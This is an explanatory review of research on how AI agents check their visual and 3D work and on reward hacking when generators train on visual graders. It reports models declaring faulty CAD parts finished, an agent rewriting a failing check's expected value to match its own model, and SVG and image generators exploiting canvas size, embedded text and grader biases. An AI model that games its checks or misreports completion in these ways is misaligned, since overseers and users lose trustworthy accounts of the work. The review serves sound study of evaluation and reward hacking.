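The agents in the scanned-room study could already check their geometry when they received a point cloud. According to their tool-call logs, they computed histograms of the points before building, and the stronger models also fitted flat planes to the points and grouped them into clusters. Where Long and colleagues could trace an object's position to one of these measurements, the two typically differed by only 2.5 centimetres.

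After saving a first scene, the agents usually measured the points again, but only 11 of 380 runs with a point cloud included an explicit comparison between the points and the scene the agents had built.

The agents also trusted the point cloud too much. In ten rooms, Long and colleagues shrank or enlarged the point cloud and camera path by up to 25 percent without changing the video. The finished rooms changed size almost in proportion. When given only the video, the same models were typically off by only 4.6 to 10.4 percent in size. The video therefore contained evidence against the largest distortions, but the agents mostly didn't use it.

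Long and colleagues then automated the missing comparison. Each time the agent saved a scene, a program traced lines of sight from the camera positions into the scene and checked the surfaces they hit against the point cloud. The agent received a report giving the share of visible surface that lay within 10 centimetres of the points. The report also listed up to five objects with the largest errors, and how far and in which direction each was off. The agent could have worked this out for itself. In a control group, the program ran the same comparison but did not show the agent the result.

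With the report, revision raised Terra's geometric score by 5.2 points between its first and last saved scenes, compared with 1.2 points in the control group. Sol gained 5.9 points with the report and 0.4 without it. Both differences are statistically clear, at 3.9 points for Terra after rounding and 5.5 for Sol. Part of Sol's difference comes from one room where the report helped it correct a badly misplaced first scene, and without that room the difference is 3.7 points. Astra's difference of 2.8 points could be due to chance, and its final scenes were almost equally accurate with and without the report.

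The agents used the information in the report. When the report named an object and Sol saved another version, it had edited that object 68 percent of the time. In the control group, which did not see the report, Sol edited the named objects 14 percent of the time.

The evidence has two gaps. Long and colleagues tested the report on the same 30 rooms they used to design it. The agents in this experiment also couldn't see their renders, so it is unclear how much the report would help agents that can. The report also can't correct a faulty reference. If the point cloud is 25 percent too large, a room built to match it will get an excellent report.

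### Declaring a part finished

A hidden error does the most harm when the model declares the work finished. *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) studies this decision in computer-aided design (CAD), where a model writes code that defines a machine part with exact dimensions. The paper defines a silent failure as a case where the code produces a valid, renderable part and the model reports that it is done, but the part fails at least one stated requirement.

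This study is about completion claims. The models received feedback as a list of measurements and never saw pictures of their parts, so the results don't show how well they would have judged those parts from renders.

The 13 tasks included a flange with a ring of bolt holes and a shaft with several steps. A program tested the finished parts with 122 checks in all. Four models from three developers each attempted every task three times, for 156 attempts per condition.

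| Condition | Silent failures | Completion claims that were correct | Parts that met every requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no feedback | 22 (14.1%) | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| Measurements, old claim rule | 14 (9.0%) | 67.6% | 64.1% |
| Measurements, new claim rule | 5 (3.2%) | 96.0% | 77.6% |
| Planner, coder and checker | 4 (2.6%) | 95.5% | 61.5% |

Under both claim rules, the model received measurements of each part it built, such as its overall dimensions, its volume, and the position and depth of each hole. The feedback didn't include the target values or a verdict. The old rule let the model send new code and declare the part done in the same message, before seeing the new measurements. Under the new rule, the program rejected such a claim, sent the measurements and prompted the model again.

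The new rule made claims far more reliable, a statistically clear result, but its effect on silent failures alone is less certain. Silent failures fell from 14 to 5 (p = 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold), though Qwen3.7-Max went from none to two. Rodrigues and colleagues also ran the old rule for two of the models three months after the new one, so the rule may not have been the only difference.

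Most of the wrong claims made without feedback would be obvious to a user. In 33 cases, the model declared success although its code had produced no valid part. The others, the silent failures, were serious faults, typically a missing recess or holes in the wrong place. They weren't near misses, since halving every tolerance didn't change any verdict.

In the last condition, one model played all three roles, and the checker saw the measurements but not the targets that the automatic tests used. The checker's approvals were about as reliable as claims under the new rule but less frequent, at 57.1 percent of attempts compared with 80.8 percent. Strictness explains little of the difference, because 53 of the 67 unapproved attempts had produced no valid part. In the other 14, the checker rightly held back 3 faulty parts and wrongly held back 11 correct ones. Rodrigues and colleagues suggest that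 the code failed more often because the coder received the checker's comments instead of the raw measurements.

Seeing the measurements doesn't guarantee the right decision either. DeepSeek-V3.2 built a bushing, a sleeve that needs a hole all the way through, but the hole stopped halfway. The model's last message noted that the measured depth was half the required length, yet declared the part done. The Claude grader at Anthropic made a similar mistake when it found real problems and then approved the work.

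### Faults inside an object

More than half of the silent failures came from two parts, and Rodrigues and colleagues link them to complex internal features, which a normal render shows poorly. In one attempt, Claude Haiku 4.5 made a plate 8 millimetres thick with four holes only 5 millimetres deep. From above, such holes can easily look as if they go all the way through.

*LAB2SIM* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault of this kind in laboratory glassware. The system rebuilds equipment from video for use in a physics simulator. One object was a separatory funnel, which has a tap at the bottom for draining liquid. The agent that built it had refined the shape by looking at renders. In the simulator, the funnel held liquid but didn't drain when the tap was opened.

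The full system avoids this with a verifier, which is the same model, GPT-6 Astra, in a separate session. The verifier compares renders with the video and also checks the geometry in the Blender file to see whether openings and cavities connect. If the ordinary views aren't enough, it can request a cross-section. With the verifier's feedback, the funnel drained. But this is only one funnel, and Astra also built a working one in a comparison run without the LAB2SIM system, so the example illustrates the fault but doesn't measure how much the verifier helps. It does show that a model grading its own work can use better evidence than an outside view, because it has the file and can cut the object open.

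### Checks that cannot fail

A measurement helps only if the expected value comes from somewhere other than the work being measured. In *From Point Clouds to Engineering Models*, Du, Nousias and colleagues (2026) found that agents sometimes take that value from their own work. The researchers gave five agents laser scans and other 3D scans of 128 real sites, including buildings, bridges and tunnels. The agents had to produce engineering models, in which every wall, door and beam is a separate, labelled object that connects properly to its neighbours. The agents could write their own checks as they worked.

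While rebuilding a bridge, Kimi K3.1 Pro wrote a check on the thickness of a component. When the check failed, the agent changed the expected thickness to match the model it had built. Other scripts counted the components in a model and compared the total with the list that had generated them. Such a check passes even if half the doors are missing, as long as the list omits them too.

The agents did better when the scan supplied the expected value. Four of the five measured the distance between the scan and their model in at least 95 percent of runs. The best of them, GPT-6.1 Sol, built models with a surface within 5 centimetres of 95.6 percent of the scanned points on average. When Du and colleagues removed the instructions to verify the work in a test on 22 sites, Sol's figure fell from 94.9 to 90.3 percent, but its accuracy in labelling components fell by only 1.5 points.

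Labels were less accurate because the distance check reveals little about whether they are correct. A closed door is almost level with the wall around it, so if an agent builds an unbroken wall across the doorway, the scanned points on the door still lie close to a surface and the check detects no error. In one interior with 38 doors, three agents built none, Sol built 13 and Claude Opus 5.5 built 16. Sol's labels overlapped with the correct ones by an average of 63.2 percent across component types.

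A picture was the better check for the doors. Opus had missed a closed door in one building but noticed it later in an image of the wall, in which it had coloured each scanned point by how far the point stood out from the surface. Du and colleagues read 35 runs closely, and this was the only one in which they found an agent rechecking its labels against an image after building the components.

Matching the scan closely can even make a model less usable. Sol often copied the bumps in a scan with many small pieces of mesh, while Opus used clean solid shapes. Opus came second on distance from the scan but did best on the engineering tests, which check, for example, whether beams rest on supports and doorways are clear. Its models passed every applicable test at 37.5 percent of sites, compared with 27.3 percent for Sol. Some of Sol's models failed because they were too large for the checking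 program, but Opus also led at the sites where no agent's model exceeded the size limit.

Telling Sol about the engineering requirements in its prompt didn't raise the number of sites it passed. Giving it the correct label for every scanned point raised its labelling accuracy by 27.1 points but didn't improve its results on the engineering tests. Measuring one property can help a model repair that property without improving the others.

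### Which requirements can be measured?

Even a good external check covers only what its designer thought to measure. When Rodrigues and colleagues reviewed their own tests, they found that the first version didn't check how deep a hole went, among other things. Stricter tests changed 18 of 519 verdicts from pass to fail, and exposed 17 silent failures that the first version had missed.

The requirement also has to be unambiguous. One CAD task asked for an L-shaped bracket with a base of 60 by 40 millimetres and an upright wall 8 millimetres thick. The tests required the wall to stand within the 40 millimetres, while the engineer who reviewed a sample of the parts thought it should be added outside, making 48. Either version can be measured exactly, but measuring the part doesn't show which one the customer wanted. This task produced 13 of the study's 31 silent failures. Excluding it, the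 new claim rule still did better than no feedback, with 2 silent failures in 144 attempts compared with 16.

The table applies these distinctions to the examples so far and to the pricing page.

| Requirement | What a render shows | External check |
|---|---|---|
| The room has the right overall size | Nothing, if the camera distance changes too | Compare one object with its known length |
| A hole goes all the way through | Often unclear from outside | Read its depth from the CAD file |
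| The funnel drains | Only the outside of the tap | Simulate the liquid |
| The yearly billing switch takes 20 percent off | The switch, but not what it does | Click it and compare the prices |
| A door is a separate object from the wall | The door, if its colour or outline stands out | Compare with a list of doors made by someone else |
| The button stays inside its card | The overflow, if it is large enough to notice | Compare the edges in the browser |
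| The page looks polished and suits the business | Most of what matters | None |

A render is still useful for requirements that a program can measure. A grader that reads only the code can miss a blank page, and a render may show a fault that nobody thought to test for. But a high mark from a model is a poor substitute for a measurement when one exists.

A program can measure parts of a page's appearance, such as the contrast between text and background, uneven gaps, and the number of colours. It can't determine whether the colours suit an accounting tool or whether the page looks like every other page a model makes. Someone has to judge that for each new page, and if no person does, the score for taste will be a model's opinion, whether or not that model made the page.

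## What does training on a visual score do to the output?

When a developer trains a generator on a grader's scores, the generator can learn the grader's preferences and mistakes. The essay experiment showed that scores can diverge from quality without any training, but the problem was limited to one conversation. Training changes the generator's weights, so the effect extends to everything it makes afterward.

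In most published cases, the grader is either a separate model whose weights stay fixed or a simple formula. These cases show what happens when a model trains on any imperfect visual score, but not what happens when the model produces that score itself.

### Scoring four drafts at once

Reinforcement learning raises the probability of outputs that score well. A common method for visual work is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several outputs for the same request. For the pricing page, one step might go like this:

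1. The model writes four pages for the same request.
2. A browser renders them, and the grader scores the screenshots 5, 6, 6 and 9.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average, 6.5, from each score. The results, known as advantages, are −1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +2.5.
4. The program adjusts the model's weights so that the fourth page becomes more probable and the other three less probable, with larger advantages pushing harder.

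Many versions also divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the scores, which is 1.5 here. Most versions limit how much a single update can gain from changing a page's probability. The updated model then receives the next request.

Each page gets a single advantage for all of its code. If the page that scored 9 has a billing switch that doesn't work, the update makes the switch's faulty code more probable along with the layout that earned the score. The advantages are also relative to the group, so in a group that scores 1, 2, 2 and 3, the update makes the page with a 3 more probable even though it is poor.

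In full, the training tries to maximise

J = E[s] − β × D

Here E[s] is the average score of the model's outputs, D measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. D is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(p/p₀) over the model's outputs, where p is an output's probability under the current model and p₀ is its probability under the starting model. The divergence is zero if the model hasn't changed.

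The KL penalty keeps the model near the kind of work it produced before training, where the grader is more likely to be reliable. Suppose one page in ten has a colour gradient, and those pages all score 2 points higher than the rest. The exact solution to the training objective multiplies the odds of a colour gradient by exp(2/β), where β is the weight on the penalty. With β at 4, the share of pages with gradients rises from 10 to about 15 percent. With β at 1, it rises to 45 percent, and as β approaches zero, it approaches 100 percent.

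The calculation is the same whether a page's gradients really make it 2 points better or the grader merely overrates them, so the penalty slows both reward hacking and real improvement.

### Why the model learns bias but not noise

In the equation s = q + b + e, subtracting the average removes any part of the grader's bias, b, that is the same for every page, but it doesn't remove a bonus given to only some pages.

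Suppose all four drafts deserve a 6, but two have gradients and the grader gives gradients 2 extra points. The scores are 8, 8, 6 and 6, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, although the drafts are equally good. Every group that contains both kinds of draft pushes the model toward gradients.

The noise, e, has no constant direction, so it largely averages out over many groups, just as it does over repeated gradings of one page. Even if gradients made pages 1 point worse, pages with them would still score 1 point higher on average, so the model would learn to add them.

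A formula or a fixed neural network often gives the same picture the same score every time. Its noise is then zero, so all of its errors are part of b, and the generator can learn to exploit any errors that differ between drafts.

### Shortcuts in vector drawings

In *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to redraw a given image as SVG code. The score compared the rendered drawing with the original in several ways, using formulas and fixed networks, and included a reward for short code. After supervised training on 1.7 million examples, the models drew 64 versions of each of 32 images per step, for 500 steps. That is about a million drawings, so a trick that occurred once in 10,000 attempts would turn up about 100 times, even before training made it more common.

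The training worked well overall. For a Qwen2.5-VL model with 7 billion parameters, the mean squared error against the original fell from 8.60 to 4.01 on a set of difficult drawings. LPIPS, a measure of visual difference that was not part of the score, fell from 16.58 to 9.74. On all three sets that the training had not covered (emoji, fonts and icons), LPIPS improved but structural similarity, another standard measure, got worse.

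The supervised stage mattered because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already sometimes produces. In a separate comparison, the error was 14.23 without that stage and 4.42 with it.

Rodriguez and colleagues set β, the weight on the drift penalty, to zero in these runs after an earlier test in which the penalty made the reward level off too soon. They suggest that the target image already limits how far the model can drift. They also warn that the model becomes increasingly specialised in SVG and may get worse at following instructions in general, which is the kind of drift the penalty is supposed to limit.

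During development, the models found several ways to score well without drawing better. One exploited the fact that an SVG file specifies its own canvas size. The renderer at first used that size, and the program shrank the original image to match before comparing the two. The model learned to declare tiny canvases, such as 1 by 1, which left so little detail in either picture that they matched well. After discovering this, Rodriguez and colleagues began rendering every drawing at the original image's size, which prevents the exploit because the model no longer controls the size used for the comparison.

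The reward for short code caused a different problem. Its formula is

length reward = 1 − (max(0, L − L₀/2) / L₀)²

where L is the length of the model's code and L₀ is the length of the reference code. Code as long as the reference earns 0.75, and code half as long earns the maximum of 1. In some runs, the model wrote shorter and shorter drawings until its output became unusable. Rodriguez and colleagues explain that the reward went on rising below half the reference length, but the formula they give stays at 1 there. If the formula is right, nothing rewarded the last cuts, but nothing discouraged them either.

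Giving the length reward a weight of only 0.1 early in training and raising it gradually proved more stable than giving a fixed score of −1 to code below half the reference length. At a weight of 0.1, cutting the code from the reference length to half gains 0.025 points, so it raises the total score only if the rest of the score falls by less than that. The length reward still gives full marks to half-length code, however much code the drawing needs, so the fix depends on the model drawing well by the time the weight rises.

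GVR-Coder, which repairs SVG diagrams, ran a similar risk. Rewarding tidy diagrams could favour overly simple ones, since a diagram with few elements has little that can overlap or be misaligned.

Another shortcut appeared when the model drew from a written description instead of an image. Part of the score came from CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a text. The model learned to write the description into the drawing as text, which raised the CLIP score without depicting anything. Rodriguez and colleagues removed such text before scoring and added a VLM's judgement to the score. With text removed, a drawing of a shop sign may get no credit for its lettering, even when the description asks for it.

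The gains that remained after this fix are hard to assess. The generator was Qwen3-8B, a text-only model. It was trained on photo captions, and its accuracy rating on similar captions rose from 2.74 to 3.65 out of 5. On descriptions of icons, the rating rose only from 3.77 to 3.88. A small Qwen2.5-VL model supplied the training score, and a larger one gave the accuracy ratings. The ratings may therefore reflect biases that the two graders share, although Rodriguez and colleagues tuned the larger model's prompt to match human preferences.

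### Zero for a page that doesn't render

Some failures can be detected without judging visual quality. ReLook, for example, gives a web page a score of zero if any of its screenshots is invalid. This prevents a broken page from earning a reward because its code looks plausible or because the grader gives a blank screen too high a score.

The rule does nothing about pages that render but don't work, such as the pricing page with the dead switch.

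In GRPO, a zero also affects the other drafts in its group. If four pages score 0, 6, 6 and 8, the average is 5, so training makes both pages that scored 6 more likely. Without the broken page, the average would be 6.67 and training would make them less likely. When all four drafts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the request. Scoring broken pages as zero is most useful when failures are neither very common nor the main difference between drafts.

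### Image generators take on the grader's taste

Developers often train image generators on scores from preference models, which are networks that have learned from people's choices between pairs of pictures. HPSv2 and PickScore are two widely used ones. *Step Back to Move Forward* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared generators trained on each, using the image model FLUX.1-dev and DanceGRPO, a version of GRPO for image models.

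After training on HPSv2.1, the pictures had abnormal lighting, exaggerated highlights and too much local contrast. Training on PickScore made the pictures darker and full of fine texture, with blurry edges and unclear shapes. The table shows how five automatic measures changed. CLIPScore measures how well a picture matches the prompt, and ImageReward and HPSv3 are also preference models.

| Trained on | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | CLIPScore | ImageReward | HPSv3 |
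|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 0.305 | 0.230 | 0.388 | 1.127 | 13.683 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.359 | 0.227 | 0.362 | 1.273 | 14.400 |
| PickScore | 0.323 | 0.239 | 0.376 | 1.162 | 12.626 |
| HPSv2.1 and CLIPScore | 0.347 | 0.228 | 0.386 | 1.263 | 14.120 |

HPSv2.1 and PickScore each rose most when the model trained on that score alone. In both cases, two of the four measures left out of training rose and two fell, so a developer could argue that the pictures got better or worse by choosing which of those measures to report.

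In *Follow-Your-Preference++*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the two graders' preferences in their training data. They sampled 1,000 pairs of pictures from each grader's data and had GPT-4 rate every picture. In HPSv2's data, the pictures people chose scored 1.4 points higher than the rejected ones for brightness, 3.6 for composition and 4.1 for colour. In PickScore's data, all three gaps were within 0.3 points of zero.

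This fits HPSv2's tendency to give higher scores to bright, intricate and vivid pictures. It explains PickScore less well, because gaps near zero suggest that brightness has little effect on its scores, not that darker pictures score higher. PickScore may only seem to favor dim, plain pictures when compared with HPSv2.

The same bias can help one generator and harm another. Yuan and colleagues trained inpainting models, which fill in a missing part of a picture, using direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO makes the better of two outputs more probable relative to the worse one. For each training pair, the grader chose the best and worst of 16 candidates. GPT-4 then scored the trained models out of 100.

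BrushNet, which already produced vivid pictures, rose from 79.4 to only 79.9 after training on HPSv2's choices, but to 82.7 after training on PickScore's. FLUX.1 Fill, which produces plainer pictures, rose from 83.9 to 84.7 with HPSv2 and to 84.2 with PickScore. Pushing a model towards stronger colour seems to improve plain pictures and spoil vivid ones.

To reduce reward hacking, Wu and colleagues change how the image generator explores during training. The generator starts from noise and removes it in steps. At one randomly chosen step, their method moves forward under strong guidance from the prompt, back under weak guidance, and forward again, which should bring the picture closer to what the prompt describes. It does this for half of the samples and trains the model to reach the corrected point directly.

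In a comparison of 360 samples, people preferred Wu and colleagues' method to DanceGRPO 73 percent of the time for matching the text, 69 percent for image quality and 68 percent for aesthetics. The method also scored higher on average on the reward it trained on, with 0.378 against DanceGRPO's 0.359 on HPSv2.1 and 0.241 against 0.239 on PickScore. But Wu and colleagues say that their more natural example pictures scored slightly lower than DanceGRPO's.

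The result shows that the training method matters as well as the grader. With PickScore, for example, the two methods had almost the same average score. But the comparison left out the original FLUX model, so it doesn't show whether people liked the pictures more after training than before. Training on HPSv2.1 with the new method gave a CLIPScore of 0.369, higher than DanceGRPO's but below the original model's 0.388.

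### A second grader for artefacts

Highlights and dark textures depend on the grader, but some faults appear with every grader. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro on four rewards: an object detector that checks for the things in the prompt, a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether the picture matches the prompt, HPSv2, and HPSv2 combined with the detector.

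HPSv2 led to oversaturated colours, while the detector and the VLM led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects. With all four rewards, the model also produced artefacts such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

Hong and colleagues then tested whether graders notice such faults. They collected 202 pairs, each with a clean picture and one with artefacts for the same prompt. HPSv2 scored the clean picture higher in 108 pairs, or 53 percent, which is about chance. The detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs.

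HPSv2 does much better on ordinary pictures. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its choice matches people's on 70 percent of pairs, averaged over four test sets. A developer who saw only that figure would not know that HPSv2 can barely detect artefacts.

Artefacts can spread even if the grader doesn't reward them. A grader that misses artefacts doesn't penalise them, so a change that makes colours stronger or objects easier to detect can also add artefacts without lowering the score.

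The remedy that Hong and colleagues propose is a second grader, which they call ArtifactReward. A small Qwen2.5-VL model answers whether the picture contains unrealistic artefacts, and the score is

p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

where p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers. The model's weights don't change. A program instead rewrites the question over and over, using about 200 labelled pictures, and keeps the wording that best separates clean pictures from flawed ones. The resulting grader ranked 80 percent of the 202 pairs correctly, counting ties as half.

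Adding this grader to the reward raised the realism scores that GPT-4o gave the generators' pictures on a separate benchmark. The table shows the results for two sizes of Janus-Pro, rounded to two decimals. Consistency measures whether the picture shows what the prompt implies.

| Generator and reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-1B, before training | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
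| Janus-Pro-1B, HPSv2 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Janus-Pro-1B, HPSv2 and artefact grader | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Janus-Pro-7B, before training | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Janus-Pro-7B, HPSv2 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Janus-Pro-7B, HPSv2 and artefact grader | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Both models' aesthetics scores fell when Hong and colleagues added the artefact grader to the reward. They expected this because the training then favoured exaggerated colour less. If GPT-4o overrates strong colour, the lower scores don't mean the images got worse. Only people could settle whether it does, but both of the paper's benchmarks use models as judges.

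When trained with HPSv2 alone, the smaller model improved in aesthetics, consistency and realism. The larger model improved in aesthetics but got worse on the other two, as would be expected from reward hacking. Even a biased score may help a weaker generator because it has more room for real improvement. Two models are too few to establish this, but the results are a reason not to assume that a reward that worked on a small model will work on a better one.

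The artefact grader still misranks about one pair in five, so a generator trained on its score for long enough could learn to produce the artefacts it misses.

### Averaging several graders

Averaging the scores of several graders reduces the biases that differ between them, but not those they share. If the differing biases are independent, averaging nine graders cuts their typical effect on the score to a third.

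In Wu and colleagues' results with DanceGRPO, training on HPSv2.1 alone lowered CLIPScore from 0.388 to 0.362. Adding CLIPScore to the reward prevented most of that drop, leaving it at 0.386, but reduced the gain in HPSv2.1 from 0.054 to 0.042. PickScore, which was in neither reward, fell in both cases.

Adding two scores together doesn't guarantee that both influence the result. When Hong and colleagues combined HPSv2 with the object detector, the gains were steadier, but the pictures remained unrealistic and oversaturated because training still favoured HPSv2. The frequent ties in their test suggest one reason. If the detector gives every draft in a group the same score, only the HPSv2 score determines which drafts are above average.

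Because their nine graders use different scales, Yuan and colleagues have each grader rank the 16 candidates for a picture, then average the ranks. The candidates with the best and worst average ranks become the training pair. After this training, GPT-4 gave BrushNet 82.2 and FLUX.1 Fill 84.6. Both scores are close to those from training with the better single grader, and the developer doesn't have to know in advance whether HPSv2 or PickScore suits the generator. GPT-4's ratings of brightness, composition and colour fell between those from training with HPSv2 alone and PickScore alone.

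Graders with shared preferences can still fail to reflect the same decline in quality. As Yuan and colleagues increased the amount of training data chosen by HPSv2, scores kept rising from HPSv2 and from three automatic graders that had no part in choosing the data, including PickScore. GPT-4's scores fell markedly in the later stages. If GPT-4's scores were accurate, the other four graders all missed the decline.

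Yuan and colleagues later found that generators trained with the averaged ranks still showed some reward hacking. They propose calibrating the graders against one another and report that this reduces the problem further. Calibration can correct a grader that dominates the others, but it can't correct a bias they all share, such as rewarding bright pictures.

### Stopping early

Reward hacking tends to get worse as training continues, so a developer can also stop training before it becomes severe. Hong and colleagues planned about 3,000 steps for each reward. With HPSv2 as the reward, the measures began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. Stopping there would have avoided the collapse, but measures of whether the right objects were in the right places had already fallen by then, while HPSv2's score rose. Like the drift penalty, early stopping limits how much the model changes but doesn't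 correct the direction of the change.

The developer also needs a way to tell when to stop training. The training score can't provide it, because that score rises during reward hacking by definition. Liu and colleagues tracked a second score, PickScore, that was not part of the training. They trained the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 150 steps using their own grader, which reads the generator's internal representation of a picture before its conversion to pixels. The training method adjusts the generator directly along the slope of the score instead of comparing groups of outputs.

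Both scores rose together, and Liu and colleagues saw no obvious reward hacking in these early steps. But in longer runs, the generator began to add objects that didn't belong in the picture, and its style drifted. Liu and colleagues also caution that a grader that works before the image is converted to pixels may give too little weight to flaws in the finished picture, which training can then amplify.

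The 150-step test doesn't show whether PickScore would have revealed the later problems. PickScore would probably miss at least one kind of drift, since training on it produced dark pictures with blurry shapes in Wu and colleagues' experiment. If a generator drifted the same way while training on another score, its PickScore could keep rising and the developer would have no reason to stop training.

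## Can a model safely train on its own visual judgement?

The graders in those training runs were separate from the generator. A unified multimodal model can grade its own images, because its image-understanding branch can score what its image-generation branch produces. Developers don't need to collect human preferences or run a second model, and several groups report that images follow their prompts better after this training. This is the strongest case for self-grading, although it concerns images the model generates directly rather than pages or scenes it writes as code.

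Most of the experiments below use BAGEL, an open model that handles the two tasks with largely separate sets of weights. The two sets exchange information as the model works.

### Is reading a picture easier than making one?

Training a model on its own visual judgement assumes that the part of the model that understands images is better at its job than the part that generates them. *SRUM* (Jin, Niu and colleagues, 2025) shows an example where a model draws the wrong picture for a prompt but can recognise that it is wrong. *Learning to Generate via Understanding* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this happens partly because developers put more training effort into understanding images than into generating them.

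One example doesn't show how general the gap between judging and drawing is. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), who developed a self-training method called UniCorn, compared BAGEL with GPT-4o on two benchmarks for judging generated pictures and concluded that BAGEL is a capable judge. They may be right, but the comparison can't show that BAGEL judges better than it draws, because judging and drawing benchmarks have no common scale.

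Pan and colleagues tested whether a wider gap makes self-training more useful. They used their method, GvU, to train two versions of X-Omni, another unified model. The versions read images about equally well, but one drew much worse. Before training, they scored 0.21 and 0.68 on GenEval, a benchmark that uses object detectors to check whether a picture contains the requested objects in the right number, colour and position. Training raised the lower score by 138 percent and the higher one by 19 percent.

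The percentages exaggerate the difference because the weak version started so low. Its score rose to about 0.50, and the better version's rose to 0.81. Each closed roughly two fifths of the distance to a perfect score, so the result fits the simpler explanation that the weaker model had more room to improve.

A control experiment by Jin and colleagues gives more direct evidence. They trained BAGEL on its own pictures twice, once weighting all the pictures equally and once weighting them by BAGEL's scores. On T2I-ReasonBench, which uses prompts that require some reasoning, BAGEL scored 43.82 before training, 45.37 after training without the scores and 46.75 after training with them. The pictures were the same, so the last 1.38 points came from BAGEL's judgement, but the first 1.55 points, more than half of the improvement, didn't depend on it.

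### SRUM scores the picture and its parts

A single mark for a picture says nothing about which part is wrong. SRUM therefore scores regions as well as the whole picture:

1. BAGEL draws pictures for a set of prompts, reasoning in text before it draws.
2. A separate program proposes regions that might contain objects. BAGEL names the object in each region and gives it a score from −1 to 1 for relevance and visual quality.
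3. BAGEL scores the overall layout on the same scale. The program converts this score to a range from 0 to 1, because multiplying two negative scores would otherwise produce a positive one.
4. The program stores all the scores, then trains the making branch on the pictures.

BAGEL makes a picture by starting from noise and repeatedly predicting which way to change it. In training, the program adds noise to a stored picture and measures how far BAGEL's prediction is from the change that would lead back to it. SRUM multiplies the squared error in each region by

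weight = αR + λ

where α is the layout score, R is the region's score and λ is a constant, which Jin and colleagues set to 0.5. A positive weight trains the model to reproduce the region, and a negative weight trains it to move away from it. The constant keeps the model from straying too far from its existing pictures.

In a published example for the prompt "a microwave hidden by a horse", the layout scored 1, the horse 0.95, the microwave 0.5 and the floor 0. The weights are therefore 1.45 for the horse, 1 for the microwave and 0.5 for the floor. A deformed object with a score of −0.7 would get a weight of −0.2 in the same picture. But if the layout score were 0.5, the deformed object's weight would be 0.15, and the model would learn slightly to reproduce that object.

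The main test was T2I-CompBench, which covers combinations of objects, colours, shapes, counts and positions. BAGEL's score rose from 82.18 to 86.55 when it drew straight from the prompt, and from 84.46 to 88.37 when it reasoned first. The abstract's figure of 82.18 to 88.37 compares the original model without reasoning to the trained model with it. Counting improved most, by 8.1 points when the model didn't reason first. A second unified model, BLIP3o, gained only 1.1 points overall and got slightly worse at textures.

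The size of the gain also depends on the grader. Qwen2.5-VL graded the main results. Older automatic metrics, which use specialised models for each property, showed average gains of about 2.5 points without reasoning and 2.2 with it, a little over half the gains under Qwen2.5-VL. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to the older metrics' poor handling of complex prompts. That is plausible, but the graders' different scales could also contribute, and no human ratings show which grader is more accurate.

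The improvement barely carried over to GenEval. BAGEL's counting score there rose from 0.81 to 0.83, its position score stayed at 0.64, and the average over six categories rose by less than one percentage point.

### Self-SpectraReward tries to read the prompt back

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Read It Back*, avoid asking the model for a mark. Their method, Self-SpectraReward, shows the reading branch a generated picture and measures how probable the original prompt is as a text to accompany it. If the prompt asks for two cats and the picture shows five, the word "two" becomes less probable. The score is

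R = (1 / (T − 1)) × Σ log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ, y)

where the sum runs from t = 1 to T − 1. Here y is the picture, x₁ to x_T are the tokens of the prompt, and p is the probability that the reading branch gives to the next token after seeing the picture and the earlier tokens. A token is a word or part of a word. The score is the average log probability, so it is never above zero, and higher is better.

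Suppose the prompt is "photo of two cats" and each word is one token. The formula doesn't score the first word. With invented probabilities, two pictures might compare as follows:

| Word | Picture with two cats | Picture with five cats |
|---|---|---|
| of | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| two | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| cats | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average log probability | −0.28 | −0.88 |

The first picture scores higher only because of the word "two". Training compares pictures made for the same prompt, as in GRPO, so it makes the first picture more probable and the second less probable. A word such as "of" is easy to predict from the text alone, which raises every picture's score equally, so the effect disappears when the program subtracts the group's average.

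GvU uses nearly the same score, but takes the geometric mean of the probabilities instead of the average log. That would give 0.76 and 0.42 here. The two scores always rank pictures for the same prompt in the same order.

Huang and colleagues trained BAGEL for 380 steps. Each step used 16 pictures for each of 32 prompts, for a total of about 195,000 pictures. BAGEL's GenEval score rose from 84.0 to 89.5 out of 100. On TIIF-Bench, which tests how well pictures follow detailed instructions, its score rose from 75.2 to 85.1 for short prompts and from 78.6 to 84.3 for long ones.

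A model could raise this score by drawing a sign that reads "photo of two cats", which would make the prompt very easy to predict without showing any cats. Rodriguez and colleagues' SVG models learned this shortcut when CLIP supplied part of their reward. The rise on GenEval is evidence that BAGEL didn't rely on it, because GenEval uses an object detector to check for the cats themselves.

How the judgement was requested mattered more than anything else in these experiments. Huang and colleagues also trained BAGEL on scores from 1 to 5 for how well each picture matched its prompt, and on the probability of a "yes" answer to whether the picture showed what the prompt described.

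| Reward | GenEval | TIIF-Bench, short prompts | TIIF-Bench, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 84.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| Mark from 1 to 5 | 77.7 | 67.5 | 76.0 |
| Probability of "yes" | 83.1 | 77.4 | 78.9 |
| Probability of the prompt | 89.5 | 85.1 | 84.3 |

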